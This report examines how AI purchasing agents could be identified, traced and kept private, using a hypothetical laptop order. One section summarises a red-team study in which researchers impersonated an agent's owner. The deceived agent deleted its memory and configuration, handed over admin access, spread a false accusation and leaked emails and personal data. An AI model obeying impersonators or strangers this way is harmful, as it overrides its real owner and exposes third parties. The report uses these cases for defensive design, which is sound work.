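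Jin and colleagues also looked for signs of use. About 5% of the identities advertised a service through the Model Context Protocol. The researchers sampled such identities on three networks and found 605 wallets linked to them, of which 445 had sent at least one successful transaction since January, although a person could have sent those transactions. The sample did not cover the other 95% of identities, so it cannot show whether they were in use.

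Reputation scores don't fill the gap. In August, BNB Smart Chain had 62% of all identities but only 2% of the feedback. Xiong and colleagues flagged most reviewers on each of the three networks they studied as coordinated fake accounts.

The payments associated with this economy are tiny. Over 30 days, Jin's team counted 11.6 million payments on Base through x402, the stablecoin protocol for agents. They averaged 5.5 cents and totaled 639,049 dollars, which would not cover twenty purchases the size of the laptop order. These data provide no evidence that the registry is ready for 38,000 euros of credit.

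### Code as an identifier

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want to put the missing link to a person on the blockchain itself, and have built a prototype. Their paper, *Binding Agent ID*, also uses the purchase of a laptop as its example. The owner stores a biometric sample with her agent so that the agent can check that she is the one operating it. An approved institution then verifies her identity and signs a credential. She uses the credential to create a record on the blockchain through a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. She then adds a linked record for the agent.

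The agent's identifier is a short value computed from its program. When the agent contacts a supplier, it sends proof that it is running the registered program and a credential for its permissions. A thief who stole only the agent's key could not run different software under its name.

This protects well against altered programs but handles only some of the difficult cases well. Two copies of one program share an identifier, and even a harmless update produces a new one. If the program calls a model on another company's server, that company could replace the model without changing the identifier. The biometric check suits an individual with a personal agent better than a firm where several employees give instructions. The supplier could learn the owner's name only with help from someone who knows it, such as the institution that verified her, and the design still needs an issuer that people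 trust.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) bases an agent's identity on a fingerprint of the model, a record of the agent's behavior, a cryptographic key, and a delegation from a human. The behavioral record is meant to expose an operator who registers one model and then runs another, but it might also flag a legitimate upgrade or miss a substitute that misbehaves only rarely.

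Ramil and colleagues argue that central issuers are a poor fit for agents that operators copy and retire rapidly, on platforms that don't trust each other. They propose that each agent create an identifier from its own key. This is convincing for a sub-agent that exists for one second, but less so for the principal, who seldom changes and whose name the supplier most needs. They themselves leave the identification of humans to existing systems.

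A third design splits storage between a blockchain and central servers. In *TessIndex*, Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026) describe their own project, which puts ownership records and data fingerprints on the blockchain and keeps the full data on the servers. This is cheaper and keeps private details off a public record. Anyone can detect a changed file by comparing it with its fingerprint, but whoever runs the servers can still withhold the file. They also review older registries, including Agent Name Service and the NANDA Index, and conclude that these mainly help agents find and connect to one another.

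### Four issuers, five tests

The table applies the same five tests to each kind of issuer. Neither private nor state registries for agents exist yet at a significant scale, so their entries describe how they would probably work.

| Test | Cloud platform | Private registry | State register | Blockchain registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reach a legal person? | The paying customer, who may not be the principal | Yes, if it verifies principals | Yes, if it uses the company register | Only a wallet, unless another issuer checks the owner |
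| Who pays? | The platform's customers | Principals, counterparties or both | Taxpayers or registrants | Whoever registers, through a network fee |
| Who can remove an entry? | The platform, under its terms | The registry, under its contract | An authority, ideally with a right of appeal | No central body |
| Does it work across borders? | Where the platform does business | Where counterparties accept it | Where other states recognise it | Technically everywhere, but courts may have nobody to order |
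| What happens to unregistered agents? | They run elsewhere | Each counterparty decides | The state can restrict them | Nothing |

Removal is difficult in ways the table doesn't show. A platform or registry that can delete an entry overnight can put a small firm out of business by mistake, or after a false complaint from a competitor. On a blockchain, a fraudulent entry may stay up indefinitely. Deletion also harms the supplier, who may need the record months later to find out who placed an order. A registry should instead mark the entry as suspended, with the date and reason, and keep the old record.

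No single issuer passes every test, so the supplier would do best with a combination. An existing company register or the LEI system would identify the firm, the firm would vouch for its own agent, and a registry would record the link between them and any suspension. The firm's software could number the sessions. This needs less new infrastructure than a global list of agents, and the supplier could still refuse credit to an agent that no company vouched for.

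### Bills and guidelines

China has gone furthest towards a state register. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other authorities issued guidelines on agents on 8 May 2026. According to the English text in Coinlive's *China's first agent policy is introduced*, the authorities will "explore" a registration platform that would manage agents' digital identities, help users find agents and let agents declare their abilities. People could also look up who developed an agent and how it is deployed. This wording commits the authorities to studying a register but doesn't require anyone to use one.

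US Senator Mark Warner released a draft AI AGENT Act in June 2026. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026), it aims to create a federal registry of trusted agents that would act in their users' interests, much as a fiduciary must. The details in 商傳媒's *美國參議員推AI代理人法案 促建立聯邦審核信任名單* (2026) suggest that the registry would list approved providers rather than individual agents. The Federal Trade Commission would set security and identity standards and certify independent bodies to review the providers. Each agent would have to be linked to the identity of the human behind it, and users could grant or withdraw its permissions.

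Warner's draft also gives providers a reason to seek approval. Online platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers a month would have to let their users choose at least one approved agent provider. A shop that large could no longer block every outside agent, the way Amazon has tried to block Perplexity's. The laptop supplier is far below that size and could still turn agents away. As of 30 June, the text was a discussion draft that Warner had not formally introduced.

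Two other American bills cover identification but not a register of trading agents. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, introduced in July, would make AI-powered web crawlers disclose their identity and purpose to the sites they visit, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026). In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act to set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and company networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, describes the bill, which followed the break-in at Hugging Face, as a set of security standards for companies.

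None of these measures currently requires the laptop firm to register its purchasing agent. Even if Congress passed the crawler bill, the supplier would gain little from crawlers declaring their purpose, because crawlers read web pages and don't buy goods on thirty days' credit.

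## How can an agent's identity be faked, stolen or borrowed?

Someone who wants 38,000 euros' worth of laptops without paying can deceive the supplier in at least four ways. He can order under the name of an agent that isn't his. He can steal the key of the laptop firm's agent and sign with it. He can convince that agent that he is its owner. Or he can create hundreds of agents that look like unrelated customers and take a little through each. Checking signatures exposes the first fraud, but the other three can all produce orders with valid signatures, so they need different checks.

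### False names

Websites receive requests under false names every day. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026), which covers 7.9 billion requests from AI agents in January and February 2026, counts 16.4 million that falsely used the name of Meta's training crawler and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT's name. Perplexity's crawler had the highest rate of false requests, at nearly 2.4% of those under its name, so the large counts mostly reflect how busy the real crawlers are.

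An academic count is in the same range as DataDome's, which matters because DataDome sells bot detection and has a reason to stress the threat. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) looked at crawlers that send at least 90% of their traffic from one network, and treated requests from unusual networks as possible fakes. At one institution, these were 33 of the 9,103 requests made under Google's name (0.4%) and 381 of the 15,132 made under the name of Baidu, the Chinese search engine (2.5%). The institution's filters may have removed others before the researchers counted.

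A rate of 2% is tolerable for page views but not for credit. If 2 in 100 orders like the laptop order were false, the supplier would lose 76,000 euros on them, more than the 74,480 euros it would earn on the other 98 at a profit margin of 2%.

DataDome also sent requests under false agent names to about 700,000 popular sites, and most served the page. This is limited evidence that the false names helped, since most web pages are open to anyone. A false name helps only where a site gives known agents something it refuses to unknown visitors, such as a way past its bot defences.

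*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) warns that until agents can prove what they are, the names that vendors volunteer as a courtesy are a liability for everyone else. Signed requests can expose a fraudster who uses another agent's name, if the real agent signs its requests and the site checks the signatures. But a fraudster can also choose a misleading name of his own and sign correctly under it.

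### A lawful company with a familiar name

Web browsers once tried to show people which company was behind a website. An ordinary web certificate confirms only that its holder controls the web address. For an extended validation certificate, introduced in 2007, the issuer also checks that the company legally exists and that the applicant is authorized to act for it. Browsers displayed the company's name next to the address, often in green.

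In December 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll formed a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky. The well-known payments company Stripe is registered in Delaware, but American states keep separate registers, so Carroll could use the same name in Kentucky. He then obtained an extended validation certificate for his own website. He paid 100 dollars for the company and 77 for the certificate. The issuer made no mistake, because Stripe, Inc was the legal name of Carroll's company. Apple's Safari browser showed that name in place of the web address, so a visitor could not easily tell his site from the real one.

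Apple stopped displaying the company name in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox moved it to a panel that users had to click to open in autumn 2019. Google had found in tests that Chrome users were just as willing to enter passwords and card numbers when the name was missing. Google also objected that the display took up space and could show confusing names prominently.

Inattention is less of a problem for agents, because software doesn't skip a check it is programmed to make, but company names are still ambiguous. A swindler could register a company under the name of a large, solvent firm in another country and get an accurate credential for its purchasing agent. If a supplier's credit department then looked up the name, it might approve the wrong company. It should instead look up the registration number and country in the credential, which would expose the borrowed name and leave the supplier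 with the ordinary risk that a real company can't pay.

### What signed caller ID achieved

American phone companies have been signing calls since 2021, under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. Its purpose is to stop callers from displaying a number that isn't theirs. The phone company where a call starts signs the number, along with a grade for how much it knows about the caller, and the company that delivers the call verifies the signature. The grades are called attestation levels, although they have nothing to do with the hardware attestation of servers. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the US telecoms regulator, describes three:

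- **A, or full:** the phone company put the call on the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number.
- **B, or partial:** it put the call on the network and can identify the customer, but hasn't verified the link to the number.
- **C, or gateway:** it has no relationship with the caller, for instance because the call came from abroad, or it can't meet the conditions for A or B.

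The FCC quotes an industry figure that 48% of illegal calls carry an A. Yet in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which draws on hundreds of phone companies, robocalls make up only 1.6% of calls signed A, compared with 3.8% of B and 7.8% of C. Both figures can be right, because phone companies sign far more calls A than B or C. Multiplying each grade's share of all calls by its robocall rate gives

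A: 33.8% × 1.6% = 0.54%

B: 5.7% × 3.8% = 0.22%

C: 8.0% × 7.8% = 0.62%

0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.22 + 0.62) = 39%.

About 39% of the robocalls with a grade carried an A, although more than 98% of the calls with an A were not robocalls. A call graded C is almost five times as likely to be a robocall as one graded A, so the grade is informative, but an A alone isn't enough reason to trust a call. An A on a robocall isn't always an error, because some robocalls are lawful and someone with a genuine number can make unlawful ones.

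Clear errors are also common. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half carried an A or a B. The FCC's best-known case involved Lingo Telecom, which gave an A to 3,978 calls that displayed a false number and played a deepfake of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied only on its customer's assurance about the numbers.

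Phone companies grade their own paying customers, so they have little reason to be strict. Many also sell service through resellers and never learn who the caller is. Cloud platforms that issue identities to agents have the same difficulty when they know only the operator. The FCC proposes requiring the company that serves the caller directly to choose the grade. In September, 49 attorneys general urged the FCC to make phone companies vet each other more thoroughly, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Federal Government to Strengthen ‘Know Your Upstream Provider’* (2026).

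Another weakness is that many calls are unsigned. Only 54.8% of the calls in TransNexus' August data arrived with a signature. TNS (2026), a company that analyses calls for carriers, found that the largest carriers signed 85% of the traffic between them in 2025, while smaller carriers signed 17.5% of theirs. The system works only on internet-based phone networks, and many small carriers still have older equipment. A supplier that accepted both signed and unsigned orders would leave a similar gap.

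Signatures have been more useful for finding who let a call onto the phone network. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* summarises a year of investigations into suspected illegal calls. In 65% of the investigations, the phone company where the call began had signed it, which gave investigators a company to question. But 30 or more new companies appeared in these investigations in an average month, and some phone companies had registered under stolen identities. An investigator may therefore reach a company that its owners can easily abandon.

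TransNexus recommends keeping a record of each signer's past calls, a practice a supplier could copy. According to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, only 27.2% of calls from the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls carried an A that month, and most of the rest carried a B. By August 2026, 71% of calls from the top ten carried an A. The ten companies may not be the same ones, but a receiving company that had learned to distrust only B would have missed most of their calls in August. The laptop supplier should likewise count unpaid orders by issuer and give less credit on credentials from issuers with many unpaid orders.

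### Stolen keys

The largest known exposure of agent keys happened at Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and alter the site's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database held access tokens for 1.5 million agents, and anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. The database also held private messages, some containing keys that a thief could have used on other services, including OpenAI's.

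Moltbook closed the last security hole about three hours after Wiz reported the problem. Wiz says it deleted the data it had accessed, but someone else could have copied the tokens earlier. The site went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every token, so each owner had to reconnect their agent by hand. This shut out anyone with a stolen token, but also every legitimate agent whose owner hadn't noticed. If a registry of purchasing agents did the same, agents around the world would stop placing orders until their owners reconnected them.

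The better protection is a token tied to a private key that stays with the agent. With such tokens, Moltbook would have needed to store only public keys, so a thief who read the database could not have signed anything. A thief who could also alter the database might still have replaced an agent's public key with his own. A registry should therefore notify the principal whenever a key changes, and wait before accepting the new key for large orders.

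Keeping the key in protected hardware prevents copying but not borrowing, because an intruder who controls the agent's server can have the hardware sign anything. In about 45 of the phone investigations in 2025, a hacked calling platform had given an A rating to calls with false numbers, and its signatures were genuine. The supplier can't detect such an intrusion from the order's signature, so it depends on limits to the agent's authority and on monitoring.

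Revoking a stolen key doesn't always end the fraud. A few phone companies went on signing calls with revoked certificates in 2025.

### Orders from a false owner

An attacker doesn't need an agent's key if the agent will follow the attacker's orders. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in early 2026 in which six agents had email accounts, a chat server and virtual machines of their own, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead them. One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account number hadn't changed and refused. In a new private channel, the agent had no history to compare with and accepted the researcher as its owner. It then deleted its memory and configuration files on request and handed over administrative access.

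In a later test, a researcher used the same deception to make the agent email its entire contact list a false accusation against a named person. Impersonation was often unnecessary, because the agents carried out most requests from people who didn't claim to own them, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. One agent gave a list of 124 emails to a stranger who had invented a deadline. Another refused to reveal its owner's social security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it.

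These results show that such failures happen, but the researchers were looking for weaknesses and didn't try to estimate how often they occur. The agents also resisted several attacks. Newer models may be harder to deceive, but the agent in the new channel failed partly because it had no record of the owner's account number. Without that record, a more capable model would also have nothing to check the name against.

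Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions. They add that this helps only on that one chat service, and that elsewhere agents need cryptographic proof or multi-factor authentication. For the purchasing agent, ordinary software should check each message before the language model reads it. The software could accept changes to spending limits or delivery addresses only if they are signed with the owner's key, and pass on everything else as information rather than instructions. The model would then never have to judge whether a message sounds like its owner.

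The supplier sees only the resulting signed order, so it can't make this check. The firm or its software company has to do it, and it seems fair for the firm to bear the loss if neither does. Even a perfect check of the owner's signature would not protect against prompt injection, a straw principal or a thief who has the owner's phone.

### People posing as agents

People could also pose as agents on Moltbook, although the site was for agents only. Wiz found that a person could post as an agent by sending a simple request to the server, and that the site had no way to tell the difference. Agents had to solve a test before posting, but 10a Labs (2026) reports in *When Agents Talk* that people could solve it by hand or with the help of a language model.

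Moltbook also linked each agent to an owner's account on the social network X. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) calls this verification and describes every poster as an AI agent. However, the link only identifies the account that claimed an agent and doesn't show who wrote a given post. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study with data on 175,036 agents, acknowledges that it cannot distinguish autonomous agents from those that people direct or operate.

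Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate them by timing. Many of the agents ran on software that wakes them at regular intervals, while a person intervenes at any moment. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap.

An agent that posts every four hours, give or take one, scores about 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3% of the agents) and scores above 1 as signs of human influence (54.8%). The other 29.9% were unclear. Li could test this against the 44-hour shutdown, because people at their keyboards should have returned first. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

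That supports using the method to study large groups, but not to judge a single agent. Shapira and colleagues ran their agents on the same software, OpenClaw, and found that scheduled tasks frequently failed to start, so a software fault can make an agent's timing look like a person's. A person can also post on a timer and look automated. Li found no significant association between an agent's timing and signs of human involvement in its posts, such as promotional language.

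In most trade, it doesn't matter whether a person or an agent placed an order, as long as the same firm has to pay for it. It matters when a rule treats the two differently. Limits that apply only to declared agents give agents a reason to pass as people, and a marketplace that gave agents faster access to scarce stock would give people a reason to pose as agents. Limits based on the principal and the size of the deal are safer because they don't depend on guessing whether a person or an agent placed the order.

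### One party posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one party creates many identities that others mistake for separate parties. Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each, and Wiz found that the site did not limit how fast anyone could register more. Only 55,932 agents appeared in the posts and comments that Li collected over fourteen days. Anyone who judged the community's size by registrations would have greatly overestimated it, as with the mostly empty entries on ERC-8004.

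One owner can legitimately run many agents, and a large company may have thousands. The harm comes from treating those agents as independent. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, often within a second of each other, and readers might have mistaken this for a consensus. After the site intervened, the accounts' share fell to 0.5%. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns on the site, which reached about 5,000 posts in one minute.

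In trade, a Sybil attacker could write a hundred good reviews for his own shop, claim a new-customer discount a thousand times, or reserve all of a competitor's stock. He could also split a fraud into amounts too small to investigate. Valid credentials don't prevent any of this, because each false customer can have its own key and certificate. The defence has to make extra identities impossible to get or not worth having.

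Suppose a fake identity costs 2 euros to create and earns 5 euros from discounts before the shop removes it. The attacker makes 3 euros on each fake, or 3,000 euros on a thousand. The shop could remove fakes faster or require a 10-euro deposit that customers lose if they cheat. If the 5 euros come in at a steady rate, the results are as follows:

| Measure | Earned before removal | Cost to create | Deposit lost | Profit per identity |
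|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €5.00 | €2.00 | €0 | €3.00 |
| Removal in half the time | €2.50 | €2.00 | €0 | €0.50 |
| Deposit of €10 | €5.00 | €2.00 | €10.00 | −€7.00 |

Halving the time the shop takes to remove fakes leaves the attack profitable. To make it unprofitable, the shop would have to remove them in less than 40% of the original time, and the attacker could respond by claiming the discounts sooner. The deposit turns the attacker's profit into a loss without faster detection.

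It does require detection, though. If the shop catches a share *p* of the fakes and each earns 5 euros whether caught or not, the average profit is

5 − 2 − 10*p*,

which falls below zero when *p* exceeds 30%. If the fakes that escape go on to earn 20 euros, the attacker gains 18 euros on each of those and loses 7 on each of the others, and the shop has to catch more than 72%. A deposit is therefore most useful against abuse that comes to light eventually, such as unpaid bills, and least useful against well-disguised reviews. The shop also has to hold the money until the abuse would normally have surfaced.

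### What the defences cost honest newcomers

Honest customers get their deposits back, so a 10-euro deposit is trivial for the laptop firm, which has one agent. A start-up that runs a separate agent for each of 5,000 customers would have to put up 50,000 euros before its first sale. If the shop wrongly accused 1% of those agents, the start-up would lose 500 euros. Whoever judges abuse should not keep the forfeited money, since that would reward false accusations. A small deposit also wouldn't protect the laptop order itself. To deter a thief who stands to gain 38,000 euros, the supplier would need a deposit of about that amount, which is the same as asking for payment in advance.

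A limit on agents per principal hardly affects honest small firms. Suppose each principal may register ten agents, and a fraudster has to pay each straw principal 300 euros, as in the earlier example of the student. Ten fakes at a profit of 3 euros each bring in 30 euros, so he loses 270 euros on each straw principal. But the limit has to include agents that the registry has removed. Otherwise he could keep replacing them, recover the 300 euros after ten rounds of ten fakes, and profit from any further round.

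The limit should also apply to principals rather than operators, because otherwise the software company with a thousand clients would hit it immediately. Large firms would need a higher limit, and the registry could ask them for more evidence before granting it. How well the limit works depends on how well the issuer identified the principal. If a fraudster can form a new company for 100 dollars, as Carroll did, each new company allows another ten agents, so the registry has to count agents by beneficial owner instead.

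Relying on reputation is hardest on newcomers, who have no history to show. A good reputation can also be cheaper to build than it looks. Suppose the supplier gives new buyers 500 euros of credit and raises this to 5,000 after ten paid orders. A fraudster could order 500 euros' worth of goods ten times, pay each bill, and resell everything at a 10% loss. That would cost him 500 euros and let him steal 5,000 euros' worth of goods on the eleventh order. The supplier can make this less attractive by raising the credit limit more slowly and giving little weight to orders of goods that are easy to resell. It should also attach the record to the principal, so that a cheat can't start again with a new agent and an honest firm keeps its history when it replaces one.

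Newcomers differ in what they can easily offer, so a marketplace should let them choose what to offer. A firm with cash but no history could pay a deposit, and one with little cash could have an issuer verify its owner. Someone who prefers to do neither could start with a few small, prepaid orders. Verification would probably be cheapest for the laptop firm, an established company with a register entry and a bank account. Verification would also require someone to know which agents belong to the same principal.

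## Can agents be traceable without exposing the people behind them?

Anyone who knows which agents belong to the same principal may also be able to see what that principal buys, asks and plans. If the laptop firm's agent showed every website the same identifier, a few companies could compare records and work out that the firm had asked about laptops, a larger office and an employment lawyer in the same week. A competitor might pay for that information. An individual has more to lose, because a personal agent may look for a divorce lawyer or a cancer specialist before its owner has told anyone.

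SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?* describes two ways such a record could arise. A single platform could verify the owner, run her agent and log everything it does. The platform would then hold a valuable dataset, and governments would know where to request it. Alternatively, every service the agent uses could demand the owner's name, and each could then track her. Ramil and colleagues define an agent's total identity as the union of the partial identities it has in different fields. Anyone who can link those partial identities can assemble the total, even though no shop needs it.

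### How a few facts single someone out

Removing names from the records doesn't prevent this. Suppose a shop knows that an agent's owner is one of a million people. It also knows that she lives in a certain district (1 person in 50), plays in an orchestra (1 in 200) and buys diabetes supplies (1 in 20). If these facts are independent, the expected number of people who match all three is

1,000,000 × 1/50 × 1/200 × 1/20 = 5.

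One more fact that is true of one person in five would probably identify her. Facts reveal less when they are correlated. If every orchestra player lived in that district, knowing the district would rule no one out, and 250 people would remain.

Purchases are especially revealing. In *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (2015), de Montjoye and colleagues examined three months of card records from 1.1 million people. Knowing the place and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of them.

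### Pseudonyms, proofs and tokens

A registry can compute the pairwise pseudonymous identifiers in the August proposal from a secret that it shares with nobody:

pseudonym = F(registry's secret, agent's number, supplier's name)

F is a keyed hash function, which turns its inputs into a string that looks random. The same inputs always produce the same string, so a supplier can recognise a returning customer. A different supplier's name produces an unrelated string. Without a secret in the formula, anyone could run F on every possible agent number and look for a match. The registry can still do this, so the pseudonym protects the principal from suppliers but not from the registry. The pseudonym also doesn't hide anything in the order itself, such as a delivery address.

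Selective disclosure lets an agent show only part of a credential. The issuer takes each fact about the laptop firm, adds a random number, computes a fingerprint of the pair, and signs the list of fingerprints. To prove the firm's country, the agent sends the signed list, the country and the matching random number, and the supplier checks that their fingerprint is on the list. The random numbers stop the supplier from discovering a hidden fact by trying every likely value. But the signed list is the same each time, so two suppliers could use it to recognise the agent. The issuer can prevent this by giving the agent a batch of credentials with different random numbers, so that it can use each credential only once.

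With a zero-knowledge proof, the agent can prove that the issuer signed a spending limit of at least 38,000 euros without showing the signed list. The supplier checks the proof with the issuer's public key but learns neither the exact limit nor the signature. Each proof uses fresh random numbers, so even the issuer can't tell that two proofs came from the same credential. A supplier could still narrow down the limit by asking repeated questions. If each question halves the range, seven are enough to find a limit between 0 and 100,000 euros to within a thousand, so the agent's software should cap how many it answers.

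Anonymous tokens suit agents that only need to show they aren't flooding a website. The agent's software picks a random number and disguises it mathematically. The issuer checks that the principal has received fewer than, say, 100 tokens that day and signs the disguised number. The software then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen. The website accepts each token only once. Its operator learns that an issuer approved the visitor but not who the visitor is, and the issuer can't tell where the principal used the token.

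| Technique | Hidden from the supplier | Hidden from the registry or issuer | Can anyone name the principal later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise pseudonym | The name, and dealings with other suppliers | The contents of orders | Yes, the registry |
| Selective disclosure | The facts the agent withholds | Where the agent uses the credential, unless suppliers report it | Yes, the issuer, if a supplier sends it the signed list |
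| Zero-knowledge proof | Everything except the proven statement | Where the agent uses the credential, even if suppliers help | Not from the proof alone |
| Anonymous token | Who is visiting, and whether the same visitor returns | Where the principal uses the token, even if suppliers help | No |

### Escrow

Zero-knowledge proofs and tokens protect privacy best, but they leave an unpaid supplier with nobody to pursue. Escrow, which the August proposal also includes, addresses this. For example, the agent could encrypt the firm's name with the escrow service's public key. It would add a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted name matches the one in its credential, so it couldn't submit a false name.

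The private key that decrypts the name can belong to one keyholder or several. A threshold scheme might split the key into five shares, so that any three can decrypt the name but two reveal nothing. Suppose each keyholder, independently of the others, has a 5% chance of agreeing to an improper request and a 90% chance of being available for a proper one.

| Arrangement | Improper request succeeds | Proper request succeeds |
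|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 5% | 90% |
| Two keyholders, both needed | 0.25% | 81% |
| Five keyholders, any three needed | 0.12% | 99.1% |

The five-way split does better on both counts, but only if the keyholders are independent. If one government can give orders to all five, they offer little more protection against that government than a single keyholder would.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese system that splits the knowledge of who owns an agent between two state bodies:

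1. The Ministry of Public Security verifies a person's identity, including with a liveness check. It gives the State Information Center only a reference number, and would give any other organisation a different number for the same person.
2. The Center links the number to the agent's public key and issues a credential stating that the agent belongs to a verified principal.
3. The agent presents a fresh proof each time it calls a service that requires one, and the service keeps the proof.
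4. To trace the agent, a legal authority compels the Center to hand over the number and then compels the Ministry to name the person.

The Ministry knows the person and the Center knows the agent, but neither knows both. For a company such as the laptop firm, a national database of organisations replaces the Ministry.

He and colleagues, who include the system's architect and staff of the institutions that run it, are frank about the system's limits. Both bodies belong to the same state, which can compel them both. No technical control blocks an improper request, nobody notifies the person being traced, and no overseer can currently combine the two bodies' logs to audit a complete trace. The writers concede that a threshold scheme would resist abuse better. They wrote before the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, so they have no figures on how often authorities use the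 tracing power.

### The laptop order under a pseudonym

Suppose the laptop firm is about to open a second office and wants to keep this quiet. Its order could combine several of these techniques:

1. **Quotes.** The agent asks eight suppliers for prices and gives each an anonymous token. None of them learns who is asking.
2. **Order.** The chosen supplier receives a pairwise pseudonym, a signed order and the firm's encrypted name. It also receives a proof that a registered company with a good credit rating has authorised 38,000 euros. The carrier takes the laptops to a depot, because the office address would reveal the firm.
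3. **Dispute.** Thirty days pass without payment. The supplier sends a reminder through the registry, which forwards it without revealing the name. A firm that had simply missed the invoice could pay now and remain anonymous.
4. **Unmasking.** Nobody replies, so the supplier takes the order and the unpaid invoice to court. The court orders the keyholders to open that one name. The supplier gets the firm's name and registration number but no record of its other purchases.

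In practice, the supplier would probably learn the name at the second step. Few sellers would give a stranger this much credit, and EU tax rules generally require an invoice of this size to show the business customer's name and address. For this order, the main benefit is that the seven suppliers who lose the sale never learn who asked.

Consumers could stay anonymous for longer, but a court case over a 60-euro purchase would cost more than the goods. The shop and the buyer could therefore agree in advance that the keyholders will release the buyer's name if a bill stays unpaid for sixty days. The keyholders should first notify the buyer and give her time to object, because otherwise a dishonest shop could unmask customers by inventing debts.

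### Collusion and small groups

Pairwise pseudonyms no longer hide a firm once the registry cooperates with a supplier, because together they can name it. If other suppliers cooperate too, they can reconstruct the firm's purchases. Some sharing may even be permitted. NIST's security control for these identifiers, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *IA-4(8) Pairwise Pseudonymous Identifiers*, allows organisations to use the same identifier if they can show an operational need to match records or if all parties consent. Shops with a common owner might claim such a need, so a registry should publish every exception it grants.

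The Chinese system makes matching easier, because each agent also has a public identifier that is the same everywhere. He and colleagues acknowledge that services could combine their records into a profile of the agent. The profile would not include a name, but an agent that books one household's appointments or trades one firm's stock reveals its principal through its work. The State Information Center can also link all of one person's agents.

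Even a perfect proof of membership offers little protection if the group is small. If only three companies in a country use a registry, proving that the buyer is a registered company from that country leaves three candidates. Timing can narrow the group. If an issuer signs only one token all morning and a shop receives one at noon, they can guess it is the same one. A new system therefore protects its first users least, and a registry should wait until a group is reasonably large before letting agents prove membership in it.

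### Revocation checks that report back

A supplier has to know whether the firm has cancelled its agent's credential. If it asks the issuer each time, the issuer learns where the agent is shopping. Critics of digital driving licences call this "phoning home". According to ACLU's *Digital Identity Leaders and Privacy Experts Sound the Alarm*, more than 80 organisations and experts have signed a statement against it. StateScoop quotes the signatories' warning that even an inactive tracking capability "will eventually be used". Biometric Update's *Nein telefon heim* reports that Germany has responded to similar concerns about its digital wallet by committing to a design in which data comes from the user's device.

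*Let's Stop Phoning Home* (2025) points out that a supplier can check a credential's status without asking the issuer about that credential. With a status list, the issuer publishes one bit per credential, 0 for valid or 1 for revoked. The supplier downloads the whole list and looks up the credential's position itself. A list for a million credentials takes only 125 kilobytes. The issuer learns that the supplier fetched the list but not which entry it needed. Alternatively, the agent can present a recent signed statement that its credential is still valid.

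Both methods have drawbacks. A supplier may accept a stolen credential until it fetches a new list, as with the stored keys in Web Bot Auth. Two suppliers can also compare a credential's position on the list, so each single-use credential needs its own position.

Stoecker, writing to a web standards mailing list, argues that central look-ups also threaten business confidentiality. An issuer that logged them could see which suppliers the laptop firm was talking to before it placed an order. Checks on how an agent is running can reveal still more. *AgentDID* (2026), a design that tests an agent's current state as well as its identity, acknowledges that repeated checks can expose how the agent behaves, and leaves the problem to future work.

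### Leaks from companies that check identities

On 1 September 2026, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a criminal marketplace was selling access to more than 153 million scans of American and Canadian driving licences. Three days later, the identity-checking company IDScan confirmed a breach (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*). Its notice didn't include the number of people affected, and the web page was set not to appear in search results. *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale* (McConvey, 2026) gives a higher total that includes other documents. A breach filing later that month listed 13 million people (Gonzales, 2026, *IDScan Breach Filing*).

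The marketplace figure is for scans and the filing's figure is for people, so if both are complete, each person's licence would have to appear nearly twelve times on average. That seems high, so the seller may have exaggerated or the company may not have identified everyone yet.

Smaller leaks have followed the same pattern. Techdirt's *Yet Another ID Verification Service Breached* (2024) describes a breach at a company that checked identities for Uber and TikTok. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor might have exposed photos of identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users.

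An issuer can reduce the damage from a breach by deleting each scan and keeping only a signed record that it checked the document. But Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) reports that hackers had a live feed of IDScan's scans for over a year. If so, deletion wouldn't have been enough, because they could have copied each document as it arrived. Collecting fewer documents, for example by accepting a credential from the owner's bank, would have helped more.

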